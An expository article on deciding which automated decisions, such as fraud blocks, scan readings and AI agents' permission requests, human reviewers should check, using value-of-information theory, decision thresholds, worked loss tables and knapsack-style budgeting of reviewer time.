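# Allocating scarce human review of automated decisions by the value of information

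## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Allocating human review by the value of information is a method for deciding which automated decisions a person should check when there are too many to check. It comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. Someone using the method estimates how much harm checking each decision would prevent on average, then assigns reviewers to the decisions where a minute of their time prevents the most harm.

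A cancer-screening programme might use a model to read every scan and mark it as clear or suspicious. A radiologist could give any scan a second reading, but there are only a few radiologists for thousands of scans a week. A bank has a similar difficulty with card payments. Its software scores each payment for fraud, lets most through and blocks some, and a small team of analysts can review a flagged payment and reverse the software's decision. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, might work through a list of chores and stop to ask its user for permission before deleting a folder. The user could read every such request with care, but will realistically do so for only a few.

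Each scan, payment or request is a *case*, meaning one automated decision that a person could review before or after it takes effect. The *default action* is what the system does with a case if nobody reviews it. For a scan marked clear, the default is to send the patient home. The agent's designers choose what happens if nobody answers its request to delete a folder. The deletion might go ahead after a minute, or the folder might stay. The value of a review depends on what would have happened without it. If the folder stays by default, the only benefit of a review is that a legitimate deletion can go ahead, since no wrongful deletion would have happened anyway. The value also depends on when the review happens. A second reading of a scan is nearly as useful two days later, but someone has to stop an irreversible deletion beforehand.

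*Review capacity* is the reviewer time, or the number of reviews, available in a period. When capacity is fixed, cases compete for it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which deals with scarce resources in hospitals, points out that giving a resource to one patient means denying it to another. So whether a given scan deserves a second look depends on what else is waiting.

The shortage of human review is easiest to see in software, where AI now writes much of the code. In October 2026 about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the lab's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also lists as a finding that some components of AI research and development are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Steering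 involves more than reviewing, so 88% is not a review rate, but it gives a sense of how much human attention machine output can require. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) relays a study of more than 700 software firms, which found that coding agents significantly raised the amount of code developers produced but not the amount of software their companies shipped. A French account, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, attributes this to human review, saying that review times rose by 49% and that the delay cancelled all the time agents had saved in writing the first draft. Hiring more reviewers is expensive, and hurrying the existing ones tends to make them less accurate, so the remaining option is to choose what they review.

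### Probability, loss and the reviewer's verdict

Suppose that 5% of a bank's payments of some type are fraudulent. That is the *prior probability* of fraud, the probability before anyone considers the evidence in a particular case. Now a payment arrives from a phone the customer has never used. Say that 60% of fraudulent payments come from an unfamiliar device, and 10% of honest ones do. Out of 1,000 payments, 50 are fraudulent, and 30 of those come from an unfamiliar device. The other 950 are honest, and 95 of those come from an unfamiliar device. So 30 of the 125 payments from unfamiliar devices are fraudulent, which is 24%. This is the *posterior probability*, the probability after considering the evidence, and it is calculated with Bayes' rule. The terms are relative, so once the software has calculated the 24%, that figure becomes the prior for deciding whether an analyst should review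 the payment.

To choose an action based on a probability, the bank needs to know what its mistakes cost. Suppose letting a fraudulent payment through costs $500, and blocking an honest one costs $40 in lost business and annoyance. The *expected loss* of an action is its average harm and cost, with each outcome weighted by its probability. At a 24% probability of fraud, letting the payment through has an expected loss of 0.24 × $500, or $120, and blocking it has an expected loss of 0.76 × $40, or about $30. Blocking is cheaper, so the system should block by default. At 5%, the expected losses are $25 for letting the payment through and $38 for blocking it, so letting it through is better. The *decision threshold* is the probability of harm at which the best action changes, and here it lies between 5% and 24%.

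An analyst's review of the payment adds more evidence, and two numbers measure its quality. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful cases that a reviewer catches, and *specificity* is the share of harmless cases that a reviewer passes. If the analyst has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, then on average she flags 24 of the 30 fraudulent payments from unfamiliar devices and misses 6. She passes 85.5 of the 95 honest ones and wrongly flags 9.5. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities in the last two rows below.

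| What the bank knows | Probability of fraud | Expected loss if it allows | Expected loss if it blocks | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of payment only | 5% | $25 | $38 | Allow |
| Unfamiliar device | 24% | $120 | $30 | Block |
| Unfamiliar device, analyst finds fraud | 72% | $358 | $11 | Block |
| Unfamiliar device, analyst finds nothing | 7% | $33 | $37 | Allow |

The review is worth something here because one of its two possible results would change what the bank does. Suppose a colleague with the same specificity but a sensitivity of 70% reviewed the payment instead. He also knows things the software does not, so his verdict would be informative, moving the probability of fraud from 24% up to 69% or down to about 10%. But even at 10%, allowing the payment costs more than blocking it ($48 against $36), so his review is worth nothing for this payment because the bank should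 block it whatever he reports.

This is why it can mislead to choose where to send reviewers by testing whether the human has information the model lacks. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) makes this argument about radiologists who work beside an imaging model. Audits of "residual expertise" look for predictive information that only the human has. An organisation that values such information in itself can use its scarce reviews on cases where the radiologist is well informed but no action would change. The paper proves that the value of seeing the human's judgement equals the "expected boundary regret", which is in substance the average loss from keeping the model's action in cases where the human's judgement would have moved the probability across a decision threshold. The identity is old, and the paper connects it to work by Radner and Stiglitz from 1984. The paper's new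 contributions are the use of the identity to score each case and each reader, and a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

All of this assumes that the bank makes the best use of the verdict. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same assumption when it defines the value of a signal as how much it could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. But people often misinterpret what an AI system tells them, or give it too much or too little weight. The paper is about humans who receive advice from machines, but a bank can also misuse advice from humans, for instance by letting any analyst's hunch override a well-founded block.

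### What counts as a safety gain

The *value of review* is the fall in expected loss from reviewing a case instead of leaving the default action in place, before subtracting the cost of reviewer time. "Safety gain" is used here in the same narrow sense, to mean expected harm avoided. A hundred reviews that overturn thirty decisions, each of which would have done $2 of harm, save $60, while a hundred reviews that overturn a single decision and prevent a $5,000 loss save far more. Counting corrections would rank the first set higher. Any harm that reviewers cause by overruling sound decisions must be subtracted from the total.

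The value of a review is an expected value, so it doesn't depend on how the review turns out. A radiologist who rereads a scan and agrees with the model has prevented no error, but rereading it may still have been the best use of those ten minutes, because nobody knew beforehand that she would agree. The result of a single review is therefore poor evidence of whether it was a good choice.

Avoided harm is hard to observe, so researchers often measure a proxy. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) studies how to divide limited human effort among the factors that an AI system scores within a case. Its experiments use a language model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews, and the target is the historical average score. The results show how much of a full human review a few selected judgements can recover, but not whether decisions improve, as the paper acknowledges.

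The harms of different errors also have to be measured in a common unit. Dollars work for card payments, but a missed cancer and a needless biopsy have no market price, so someone has to decide how many needless biopsies are acceptable to find one cancer early. The mathematics can't determine that number. Anyone who has set a threshold for calling patients back has already made this judgement, perhaps without noticing.

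### Where the value of information comes from

The theory took shape in statistics and engineering between 1951 and 1966. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) asked when one source of evidence is better than another regardless of who uses it or what they have to decide. He called any procedure an "experiment" if its result depends, with known probabilities, on the true state of the world, so human review of a case qualifies. He used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, in which experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, in every decision problem, a person using A can attain every combination of average losses attainable with B.

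Blackwell himself tied this to a more concrete condition. If one can reproduce B by adding random noise to A's result, without knowing the true state, then A is at least as informative as B. A radiologist who reads scans on a smudged screen cannot, on average, do better than the same radiologist on a clean one. Blackwell proved the converse only where the world has two possible states, such as harmful and harmless, and left the general question open. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of the general result and extended it to experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes. It also showed that, for two states, the comparison reduces to comparing two kinds of error. In the review of automated decisions, these are missed harms and false alarms, which sensitivity and specificity describe.

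His ordering is very strong where it applies, but it leaves many pairs unranked. For example, a reader with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70% is neither better nor worse for every purpose than one with 80% and 95%. The more sensitive reader is preferable when a missed harm is ruinous, and the more specific one is preferable when false alarms are the main source of loss. Deciding which review is worth more therefore requires the probabilities and losses of a particular decision.

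Raiffa and Schlaifer supplied the procedure for doing so in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). In their "preposterior analysis", the analyst lists the results a sample could give before collecting it, works out the posterior probability and the best action for each, and averages the resulting losses, weighted by the probability of each result. The expected value of sample information is the expected loss of acting at once minus that average. The analyst can compare this value with the cost of the sample to decide whether to collect it. Raiffa and Schlaifer had business and statistical decisions in mind, but a review is also a sample, a small one consisting of one person's opinion. The payment table above contains most of the inputs for such an analysis.

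Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966) calculated the monetary value of removing a particular uncertainty. Claude Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty from probabilities alone, and Howard objected that no such measure can show how much the uncertainty matters to someone making a decision. In his example, which *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* retells, a construction company bids for a government contract that goes to the lowest sealed bid. Howard asks how much the company should pay a spy who can reveal the lowest competing bid.

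Suppose the company's own cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between zero and $2 million, independently of the cost. Without help, the best bid is $1.25 million, which wins three times in eight and yields an average profit of about $281,000. With the spy's report, the company bids just under its rival whenever that covers its expected cost of $500,000. Its average profit doubles to about $562,000, so the report is worth up to $281,000. An accountant who could tell the company its exact cost in advance would be worth only about $10,000, because knowing the cost would rarely change the bid much. The spy's information is worth about 27 times as much as the accountant's, even though the company is very unsure about both quantities.

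Howard imagined the source of such answers as a clairvoyant. In the review of automated decisions, the clairvoyant would be a reviewer who is never wrong. The value of review by such a reviewer is the *value of perfect information*, an upper limit on the real value of review. In theory, information never has negative value, because someone who uses it optimally can always ignore it. But review can have negative value in an organisation that lets fallible reviewers overrule good decisions.

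### Correcting cases and teaching a model

The field of *active learning* in machine learning studies how to choose cases for people to look at, usually to obtain labels from which a model can learn. This can resemble the problem of choosing which decisions to review, and the same reviewers may do both jobs, but a correction helps in the case under review, whereas a label helps in later cases by improving the model. A label can therefore be useful even when the decision under review was trivial or took effect long ago.

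Correcting a mistake on a $1 payment saves almost nothing, but if the payment fits an unfamiliar pattern of fraud, it could be an excellent training example, since thieves often test a stolen card with a tiny purchase before they attempt a large one. A mistake on a $50,000 transfer could lose a lot of money, yet if the transfer is of a well-understood type and its probability of fraud is close to the decision threshold, the model may learn almost nothing from a reviewer's answer. Ranking cases by how unsure the model is, a common approach in active learning, ignores the amount of money at stake.

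Some reviews serve both purposes. *When Should Humans Step In?* recommends that people fully review a random fraction of cases, both as a safeguard and to produce fresh training data for the program that estimates where human review is worthwhile. Most of these cases would not have been worth reviewing individually. But a bank that reviews only the payments it already suspects will rarely find out what it missed among the others.

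## What one review of one case is worth

A review is worth the loss it prevents in the case under review, setting aside anything a model might learn from it. Suppose the system can either allow the case or block it. Let p be the probability that the case is harmful. The loss from allowing a harmful case, L, is how much worse that is than blocking it, and the loss from blocking a harmless case, c, is how much worse that is than allowing it. Correct decisions therefore have zero loss.

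Allowing the case has an expected loss of pL, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p)c. A system that takes the cheaper action has an expected loss, without review, of

min(pL, (1 − p)c).

The two actions cost the same when pL = (1 − p)c, and solving for p gives the decision threshold:

p = c / (c + L).

The system should block only the cases above the threshold. For the bank that loses $500 on a fraudulent payment and $40 on a wrongly blocked one, the threshold is 40/540, or 7.4%. The less sensitive analyst's review was worth nothing because the probability of fraud was still about 10% when he found nothing wrong, so the bank should block the payment anyway. His colleague's all-clear lowered the probability to 6.6%, which is enough to allow the payment.

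Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this threshold to medicine in 1975, for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treating corresponds to blocking, so B is L, H is c, and the two expressions are equal. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the losses, so doubling both leaves it unchanged, although it doubles the value of every review.

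### A reviewer who is sometimes wrong

A reviewer with sensitivity s and specificity t now calls the case harmful or harmless. With probability ps the case is harmful and she flags it, and with probability p(1 − s) it is harmful and she misses it. With probability (1 − p)(1 − t) it is harmless and she flags it, and with probability (1 − p)t it is harmless and she passes it.

After each verdict the system again takes the cheaper action. If she flags the case, allowing it adds psL to the expected loss and blocking it adds (1 − p)(1 − t)c. If she passes the case, allowing it adds p(1 − s)L and blocking it adds (1 − p)tc. The value of review is the loss without review minus the smaller of the two amounts for each verdict:

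V = min(pL, (1 − p)c) − min(psL, (1 − p)(1 − t)c) − min(p(1 − s)L, (1 − p)tc).

For any reviewer who does better than chance, meaning that s + t is more than 1, this reduces to a single subtraction. If the default is to allow,

V = psL − (1 − p)(1 − t)c,

which is the harm she catches minus the cost of her false alarms. If the default is to block,

V = (1 − p)tc − p(1 − s)L,

which is the saving on harmless cases she releases minus the harm from cases she releases by mistake. If the result is negative, the system does better to keep its default whatever she reports, and the review is worth zero.

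Four cases show how much the value of a review can vary. In all of them, the reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, and c is 10. In cases A, B and C, L is 100, so the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. Case D might be an AI agent's command with a small chance of wiping a company's database. In that case, L is 10,000, so the threshold is about 0.1%.

Case A has a 1% probability of harm, so the system allows it by default at an expected loss of 0.01 × 100, or 1. The reviewer catches nine tenths of that harm, which reduces the expected loss by 0.9. Her false alarms add 0.99 × 0.05 × 10, or 0.495, to the expected loss. The review is worth the difference, 0.405.

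| Case | p | L | Default | p if she says "harmful" | p if she says "harmless" | Loss without review | Loss with review | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 100 | Allow | 15.4% | 0.11% | 1.00 | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| B | 9% | 100 | Allow | 64.0% | 1.0% | 9.00 | 1.355 | 7.645 |
| C | 50% | 100 | Block | 94.7% | 9.5% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| D | 0.5% | 10,000 | Block | 8.3% | 0.05% | 9.95 | 5.50 | 4.45 |

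A review of case B is worth about 19 times as much as a review of case A, although the system allows both. At 9%, allowing and blocking have nearly equal expected losses (9 and 9.1), so either mistake would be serious and a verdict in either direction is useful.

In case C, the reviewer's all-clear lowers the probability of harm from 50% to 9.5%, which is still just above the threshold. The expected loss would then be 9.52 from allowing the case and 9.05 from blocking it, so the system should block it whatever she says.

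Case D is unlikely to be harmful, but the possible loss is so large that the system blocks it. All the value of the review comes from releasing harmless cases. The review raises the probability of harm from zero to one in 2,000, because the reviewer will occasionally release a destructive command. An organisation that judged its reviewers only by the harm they prevented would conclude that reviewing such cases was a mistake, even though reviewing them nearly halves the total expected loss.

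These values also depend on a well-chosen default. If the system let cases like D through by default, the expected loss without review would be 50, and a review would seem to be worth 44.5. But changing the default to "block" would save 40.05 of that without any reviewer time.

### The range in which a review can help

Setting each of the short formulas to zero gives the two probabilities between which a review has any value:

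lower limit = (1 − t)c / ((1 − t)c + sL)

upper limit = tc / (tc + (1 − s)L).

de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the same limits for medical tests. Below the lower limit a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper limit the doctor should treat without testing. For the reviewer in the table, the range runs from 0.55% to 48.7% when L is 100, so case C falls just outside it. When L is 10,000, the range runs from about 0.006% to 0.94%.

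The range can change greatly with the stakes. de Rooij and colleagues report a study of how clinicians in South Africa would treat hypothetical patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. For a stable hospital patient, a rapid molecular test could change the decision if the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable patient, who is in more danger if the disease goes untreated, the range was 0.08% to 23%. So at a probability of 50%, the doctor should test the stable patient and treat the unstable one without testing.

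The case's position in the range determines which of the reviewer's two error rates matters more. Case A is near the lower end, where almost every flag is a false alarm, so reviewing it would be worth nothing if the reviewer's specificity fell from 95% to 90%. In case C, her all-clear would be reliable enough to act on only if her sensitivity were above 90.5%, and raising her specificity, even to 100%, would not help.

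The value of the two readers whom Blackwell's ordering leaves unranked also depends on the case. The one with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70% is worth nothing in case A and 1.0 in case C. The one with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% is worth 0.305 in case A and nothing in case C. An organisation that employs both could gain from sending them different cases, and a single accuracy score for each would not show this.

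### Comparison with a perfect reviewer

When there are two possible actions, a reviewer who is never wrong removes all of the expected loss. The value of perfect information therefore equals the expected loss without review, which is 1.00 for case A, 9.00 for B, 5.00 for C and 9.95 for D. It is highest at the threshold and falls on both sides.

The actual reviewer achieves 41% of this limit in case A, 85% in B, none in C and 45% in D. Ranking the cases by the value of perfect information gives the order D, B, C, A, but the correct order for this reviewer is B, D, A, C. Case D loses first place because the reviewer misses a tenth of the harmful cases, each of which does 10,000 of damage. Case C drops to last because the reviewer isn't quite sensitive enough for a review to change the decision.

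The upper limit is still useful for ruling cases out, since calculating it requires no knowledge of the reviewer. If ten minutes of an analyst's time costs 2, case A isn't worth ten minutes of review, however accurate she is.

### Informative verdicts that are worth nothing

Shannon's measure counts information in bits, where one bit is what a person learns from seeing how a fair coin landed. On average, the reviewer's verdict provides 0.62 bits in case C, 0.24 in B, 0.03 in A and 0.02 in D. Yet the verdict in C is worthless, while the one in D is the second most valuable of the four.

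*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* shows that the value of consulting a reviewer equals the expected regret of keeping the model's action after hearing their verdict. The model's action is the one that is best before the review. Its regret is its expected loss given the verdict minus the expected loss of the best action given that verdict, so the regret is zero if the model's action is still the best one.

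The proof starts from the definition of the value of review. This value is the expected loss of the model's action before the review, minus the loss of the best action after the verdict, averaged over the possible verdicts.

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of harm before a review equals the average of the probabilities after each possible verdict, weighted by how likely each verdict is. In case A, the reviewer says "harmful" 5.85% of the time, which raises the probability of harm to 15.4%, and "harmless" 94.15% of the time, which lowers it to 0.11%. The weighted average is 1%, the probability before the review. The expected loss of any fixed action is a weighted sum of the probabilities of harm and no harm, so it averages out in the same way. If the system keeps the model's action whatever the verdict, the average expected loss after the review therefore equals the expected loss before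 it.

Substituting this average into the definition shows that the value of review is the average, over the verdicts, of the loss from the model's action minus the loss from the best action. That difference is the regret, which completes the proof.

In case A the model's action is to allow. In about 94% of reviews the verdict is "harmless", so allowing is still right and the regret is zero. In the other 5.85% the verdict is "harmful". Allowing then has an expected loss of 15.38 and blocking has one of 8.46, so the regret is 6.92. The average regret across all reviews is 0.0585 × 6.92 = 0.405, the same value as before.

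Regret is never negative, so its average is positive only if at least one verdict that could occur makes a different action strictly better. Otherwise, the review has no value for that case, however much it improves the prediction. The paper tests an extreme version of this in a simulation where the human signal was highly predictive but one safe action remained best whatever the signal. The signal improved predictions more than in any other simulated condition, but its decision value was zero in all 10,000 cases of every configuration. The paper's chest X-ray experiments with real radiologists showed a similar gap between predictive improvement and decision value.

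Asking the reviewer a better question can sometimes give value to a review that had none. Suppose that in case C she may answer "surely harmless" as well as "probably harmless". Of the cases she would have called harmless, she is sure about four fifths of those that really are harmless and one fifth of those that aren't. A "surely harmless" verdict then lowers the probability of harm to 2.6%, well below the threshold. The system can allow those cases, so the review is worth 2.8 instead of nothing. She knew just as much before, but the form had only two options and didn't let her say how sure she was.

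### More than two actions

The proof does not depend on there being only two actions, so the identity holds for any finite number. The value of a review is the lowest expected loss of any action before the review, minus the average, over the possible verdicts, of the lowest expected loss after it.

Suppose the bank can also hold a payment and ask the customer to confirm it. Holding an honest payment causes a loss of 4 because it annoys the customer, and holding a fraudulent one causes an average loss of 20 because some thieves can pass the check. In case C, blocking is still best before the review, with an expected loss of 5. But after a "harmless" verdict, the expected loss is 5.5 for holding the payment, 9.0 for blocking it and 9.5 for allowing it. The verdict now changes the action, and the review is worth 1.85.

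In case B the extra action lowers the value of a review instead. Holding the payment without review has an expected loss of 5.44, compared with 9 for allowing it and 9.1 for blocking it. A review still brings the loss down to 1.355, so its value falls from 7.645 to 4.085. A low-loss intermediate action can make reviews more valuable where the verdict would otherwise not quite have changed the decision, and less valuable where the action already deals with most of the uncertainty.

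The upper limit also generalises. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) shows that the value of perfect information is the smallest expected regret that any single action can achieve, where regret now means the loss compared with the best action in hindsight. With more than two actions, some loss may remain even when the reviewer is never wrong. A hospital that is certain a patient has cancer still has to treat it, and the treatment itself brings some loss.

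The information need not come from a person. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* points out that the same identity gives the value of a further test, a second reader or an expensive piece of data. The bank could use it to compare an analyst's review with an automated text message to the customer.

### What the calculation assumes

On this account, leaving aside the reviewer's time, a review can never have negative value, because the system can ignore the verdict. The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result behind this in 1967, and Frank Ramsey had sketched it in an unpublished manuscript in the 1920s. The philosopher Skyrms discusses it in *The Value of Knowledge*. The result depends on assumptions that can each fail in real reviews.

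The probabilities before and after the verdict must be consistent, and they won't be if the system counts the same evidence twice. Suppose an unfamiliar device has already raised a payment's probability of fraud to 24%, and the analyst then flags the payment because she notices the same device. Her verdict adds no information, but a system that used her overall sensitivity and specificity would raise the probability again. The system should instead use her error rates among payments for which the model has the same data. In *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2025) avoid this double counting by measuring how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with the existing decisions and the new signal together than with the existing decisions alone. On this measure, a verdict that only repeats information already reflected in the model's output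 is worth zero.

The calculation also needs a single probability, but sometimes the evidence supports several. Suppose L is 100, c is 10, and two equally defensible models of fraud give p as 1% and 50%. The bank accepts any probability in that range. A cautious bank might choose the action whose worst expected loss is smallest. The worst expected loss is 50 for allowing and 9.9 for blocking, so it blocks. A perfect review would remove all of this loss, so by the bank's own rule it would be worth 9.9. Yet no single value of p gives perfect information a value above 9.09. Iskandar proves that this can happen in general, and warns against treating the cautious figure as the maximum found by trying every plausible probability. When the evidence supports such a wide range of probabilities, the value of a review depends partly on the organisation's decision rule.

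**The set of actions is fixed, and the review leaves the case unchanged.** Skyrms illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. A review can also harm the case it examines, though less severely. Suppose that making an honest customer wait for an analyst costs 0.5. In case A the expected cost of waiting is 0.495, which is more than the 0.405 that the review is worth. Ignoring the verdict doesn't avoid this cost, because the customer has already waited.

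Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adds cases where knowing the answer changes what the actions are worth. For example, reading a plot summary can make a crime novel less worth reading. Schwarz also shows that free information can do harm when the state of the world depends on whether one looks. In his example, a reliable predictor puts money in one of two boxes according to whether she expects the player to look out of a window first, and looking halves the player's expected winnings. Similarly, if thieves can guess which payments a bank will review, whether a payment is fraudulent could depend on whether the bank reviews it.

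A review can also reveal an action that was not on the list. An analyst who calls a customer about one strange payment might learn that someone has taken over the account, and lock it. The formula leaves this out, so it undervalues reviewers who can do more than approve or reject.

**Known losses.** The formula treats L and c as given, but people often disagree about them without noticing. de Rooij and colleagues found that most physicians say they would not treat a patient for tuberculosis unless the probability was at least 20% to 50%, while calculations from the expected harms put the threshold at 2% to 3%. The physicians' thresholds imply that missing a case is one to four times as bad as treating a healthy person, while the calculated thresholds imply that it is 32 to 49 times as bad. Someone using the calculated thresholds would therefore send quite different patients for testing than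 the physicians would.

The probability and the loss must also be separate quantities. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the usual threshold counts the same thing twice when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, as with a recurring blood clot. A bank could make a similar error. Suppose that 10% of payments of some type are fraudulent, and that half of those frauds lead to a loss of 200 while the bank recovers the money from the rest. The average loss per fraud is 100, so the expected loss from allowing a payment is 0.1 × 100, or 10. If the model instead predicts the probability of an actual loss, which is 5%, multiplying that by 100 gives only 5, half the correct figure, because the chance of recovering the money has been counted twice.

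### When the system must follow the verdict

The assumption organisations break most often is that the system takes the best action after the verdict. Many give the reviewer the final say, so the system must follow the verdict even when another action would be better. The rule that a worthless review counts as zero then no longer applies.

A reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8 is poor but better than chance, so her verdicts contain information.

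| Case | Good reviewer, final say | Poor reviewer, system may ignore her | Poor reviewer, final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.405 | 0 | −1.38 |
| B | 7.645 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| C | −0.25 | 0 | −16.00 |
| D | 4.45 | 0 | −12.04 |

Even the good reviewer does slight damage in case C, because she would release cases that the system should block. The poor reviewer still helps in case B, where the choice between blocking and releasing was close. In the other cases, giving her the final say makes outcomes worse, most of all in C and D, where her mistakes release harmful cases that the system would have stopped.

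Iskandar proves a version of this for people whose beliefs are a set of probabilities and who judge each plan by its worst expected result. Information cannot have negative value for them if they can ignore it, but it can if they have to act on it. In his example, a person can do nothing or take a bet that pays 1 if a visible signal matches a hidden state and loses 1 if it doesn't. The person has no idea whether the two always match or never do. Doing nothing guarantees zero, but for someone who must bet on one value of the signal and not on the other, the worst expected result is a loss of one half.

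An accurate reviewer with the final say can also do harm if her losses differ from the organisation's. For example, an analyst's manager might blame her for any fraud she lets through but never hear about the honest customers she blocks. She might then act as if a missed fraud cost 10,000 when it costs the bank 100, which would put her personal threshold for blocking at 0.1%. In case A, the probability of fraud is 0.106% even when she finds nothing wrong, so she would block every such payment, and the bank's expected loss would rise from 1 to 9.9. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) gives a formal example of the same problem, in which one person chooses how much information to give another, who then acts. When their preferences differ, giving full information can leave the first person worse off than giving none.

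Experiments suggest that such losses are common. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people statements that were either true or partly false, along with a simulated lie detector's verdicts, and let them make the final judgement. One version of the detector was right 89% of the time and another 54%. Letting people adjust the verdicts either reduced accuracy or made no difference. Participants departed from the detector more when it was more confident, especially when it called a statement a lie. They were members of the public, and people are notoriously bad at detecting lies, so trained reviewers may well do better. But Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of many kinds of task, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

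Professional experience doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will improve a decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges made worse decisions than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking but unimportant events. A court that could identify those judges from their records would gain by letting them override the algorithm and treating the other judges' decisions as advice.

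## Dividing a fixed budget among many cases

Once an organisation has estimated what each review is worth, it has to decide which reviews to carry out in the time its reviewers have. If all reviews take equally long, it should rank the cases by value and work down the list until the time runs out. Replacing a chosen case with one further down the list cannot raise the total value.

Reviews usually take different amounts of time, though. Checking an agent's command might take two minutes, while checking an odd payment might take ten minutes of phone calls. The useful measure is then the expected loss avoided per minute of review. The table adds review times to the four earlier cases.

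| Case | Value of review | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.405 | 1 | 0.41 |
| B | 7.645 | 10 | 0.76 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 4.45 | 2 | 2.23 |

Reviewing B is worth the most in total, but reviewing D is worth the most per minute. A reviewer with 12 minutes who follows the per-minute ranking takes D and then B, which fills the time exactly and avoids a loss of 12.10. No other selection avoids more. With 11 minutes, she takes D, but B no longer fits, so she takes A. This avoids a loss of 4.86 and leaves eight minutes unused. Reviewing B and A would have used all 11 minutes and avoided 8.05.

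### Fitting whole cases into the time

Choosing indivisible items of different sizes and values under a limit on total size is called the knapsack problem, after a hiker deciding what to pack. Checking every possible selection is feasible for four cases, which allow only 16, but not for 300, which allow more selections than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A computer can still find the best selection by building a table. For every whole number of minutes up to the limit, it works out the best total value using only the first case, then the first two cases, and so on. Each time it adds a case, it compares the best total without that case to the case's value plus the best total from the earlier cases in the remaining minutes. For 1,000 cases and an eight-hour day, this takes about 480,000 simple comparisons, which a laptop can do in a moment.

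Most organisations don't need the exact method, because the simple ranking falls short by a limited amount at most. Suppose the reviewer could do nine tenths of a review of B and get nine tenths of its value. In 11 minutes, reviewing D and that much of B would avoid 11.33, and no selection of whole cases could avoid more. The ranking falls short of this figure by less than the value of B, the first case that didn't fit. A team that does hundreds of short reviews a day would hardly notice the loss of one, and errors in the estimated values will usually matter far more. The exact method is worth using when a few long reviews take up most of the time, such as when a small team audits week-long projects by AI agents.

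### The price of a minute

Let v be the value of reviewing a case, t the minutes the review takes, and T the total minutes available. Let x be 1 if the organisation reviews the case and 0 if it doesn't. The organisation chooses x for each case to maximise the sum of vx over all cases while keeping the sum of tx within T.

Lagrange's method replaces the limit with a charge of λ for each minute. The quantity to maximise, called the Lagrangian, becomes

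Σvx + λ(T − Σtx) = λT + Σ(v − λt)x.

The right-hand side has a term for each case, so the organisation can decide on each one separately. It should review a case if v is greater than λt, that is, if the case's value per minute is greater than λ.

This also tests whether a selection is the best possible. Any selection within the time limit has T − Σtx of at least zero, so for any λ of zero or more, the largest Lagrangian is at least as large as the best achievable total. If the cases chosen at some λ take exactly T minutes, the charge term is zero and their total equals this upper bound. With 12 minutes, any λ between 0.41 and 0.76 selects D and B, which fill the time exactly, so they are the best choice. With 11 minutes, no λ fills the time exactly, because a charge just above 0.76 selects only D and one just below it selects D and B, which take 12 minutes.

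When there are many cases, some value of λ selects reviews that fill the available time almost exactly. That λ is the *shadow price*, the expected loss that one more minute of review would avoid. With only four cases, the gain from an extra minute is erratic. The twelfth minute avoids a further 4.05 because it makes room for both B and D, the thirteenth avoids 0.41 by adding A, and the fourteenth avoids nothing. In a large organisation the shadow price is much steadier, and a manager can tell reviewers to take any case where review avoids more than 0.76 of expected loss per minute. If two teams could do each other's work but have different shadow prices, moving time to the team with the higher one reduces the total loss.

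### Another reviewer or a better model

Suppose an organisation receives 200 cases like A, 60 like B, 50 like C and 40 like D every day, and has one reviewer with 400 minutes. She reviews all the D cases in 80 minutes and spends the remaining 320 on 32 of the B cases. This avoids a loss of 422.6 a day, and the shadow price of her time is 0.76 a minute.

A second full-time reviewer would cost 280 a day but avoid only 262.7, so hiring one wouldn't be worthwhile, even though the cost of 0.70 a minute is below the shadow price. The shadow price applies only to small changes in capacity, and a full-time reviewer would add 400 minutes a day. After 280 minutes, the new reviewer would run out of B cases and move on to A cases, which are worth only 0.41 a minute. A half-time reviewer would be worth hiring, because they would cost 140 a day and avoid 152.9 by working only on B cases.

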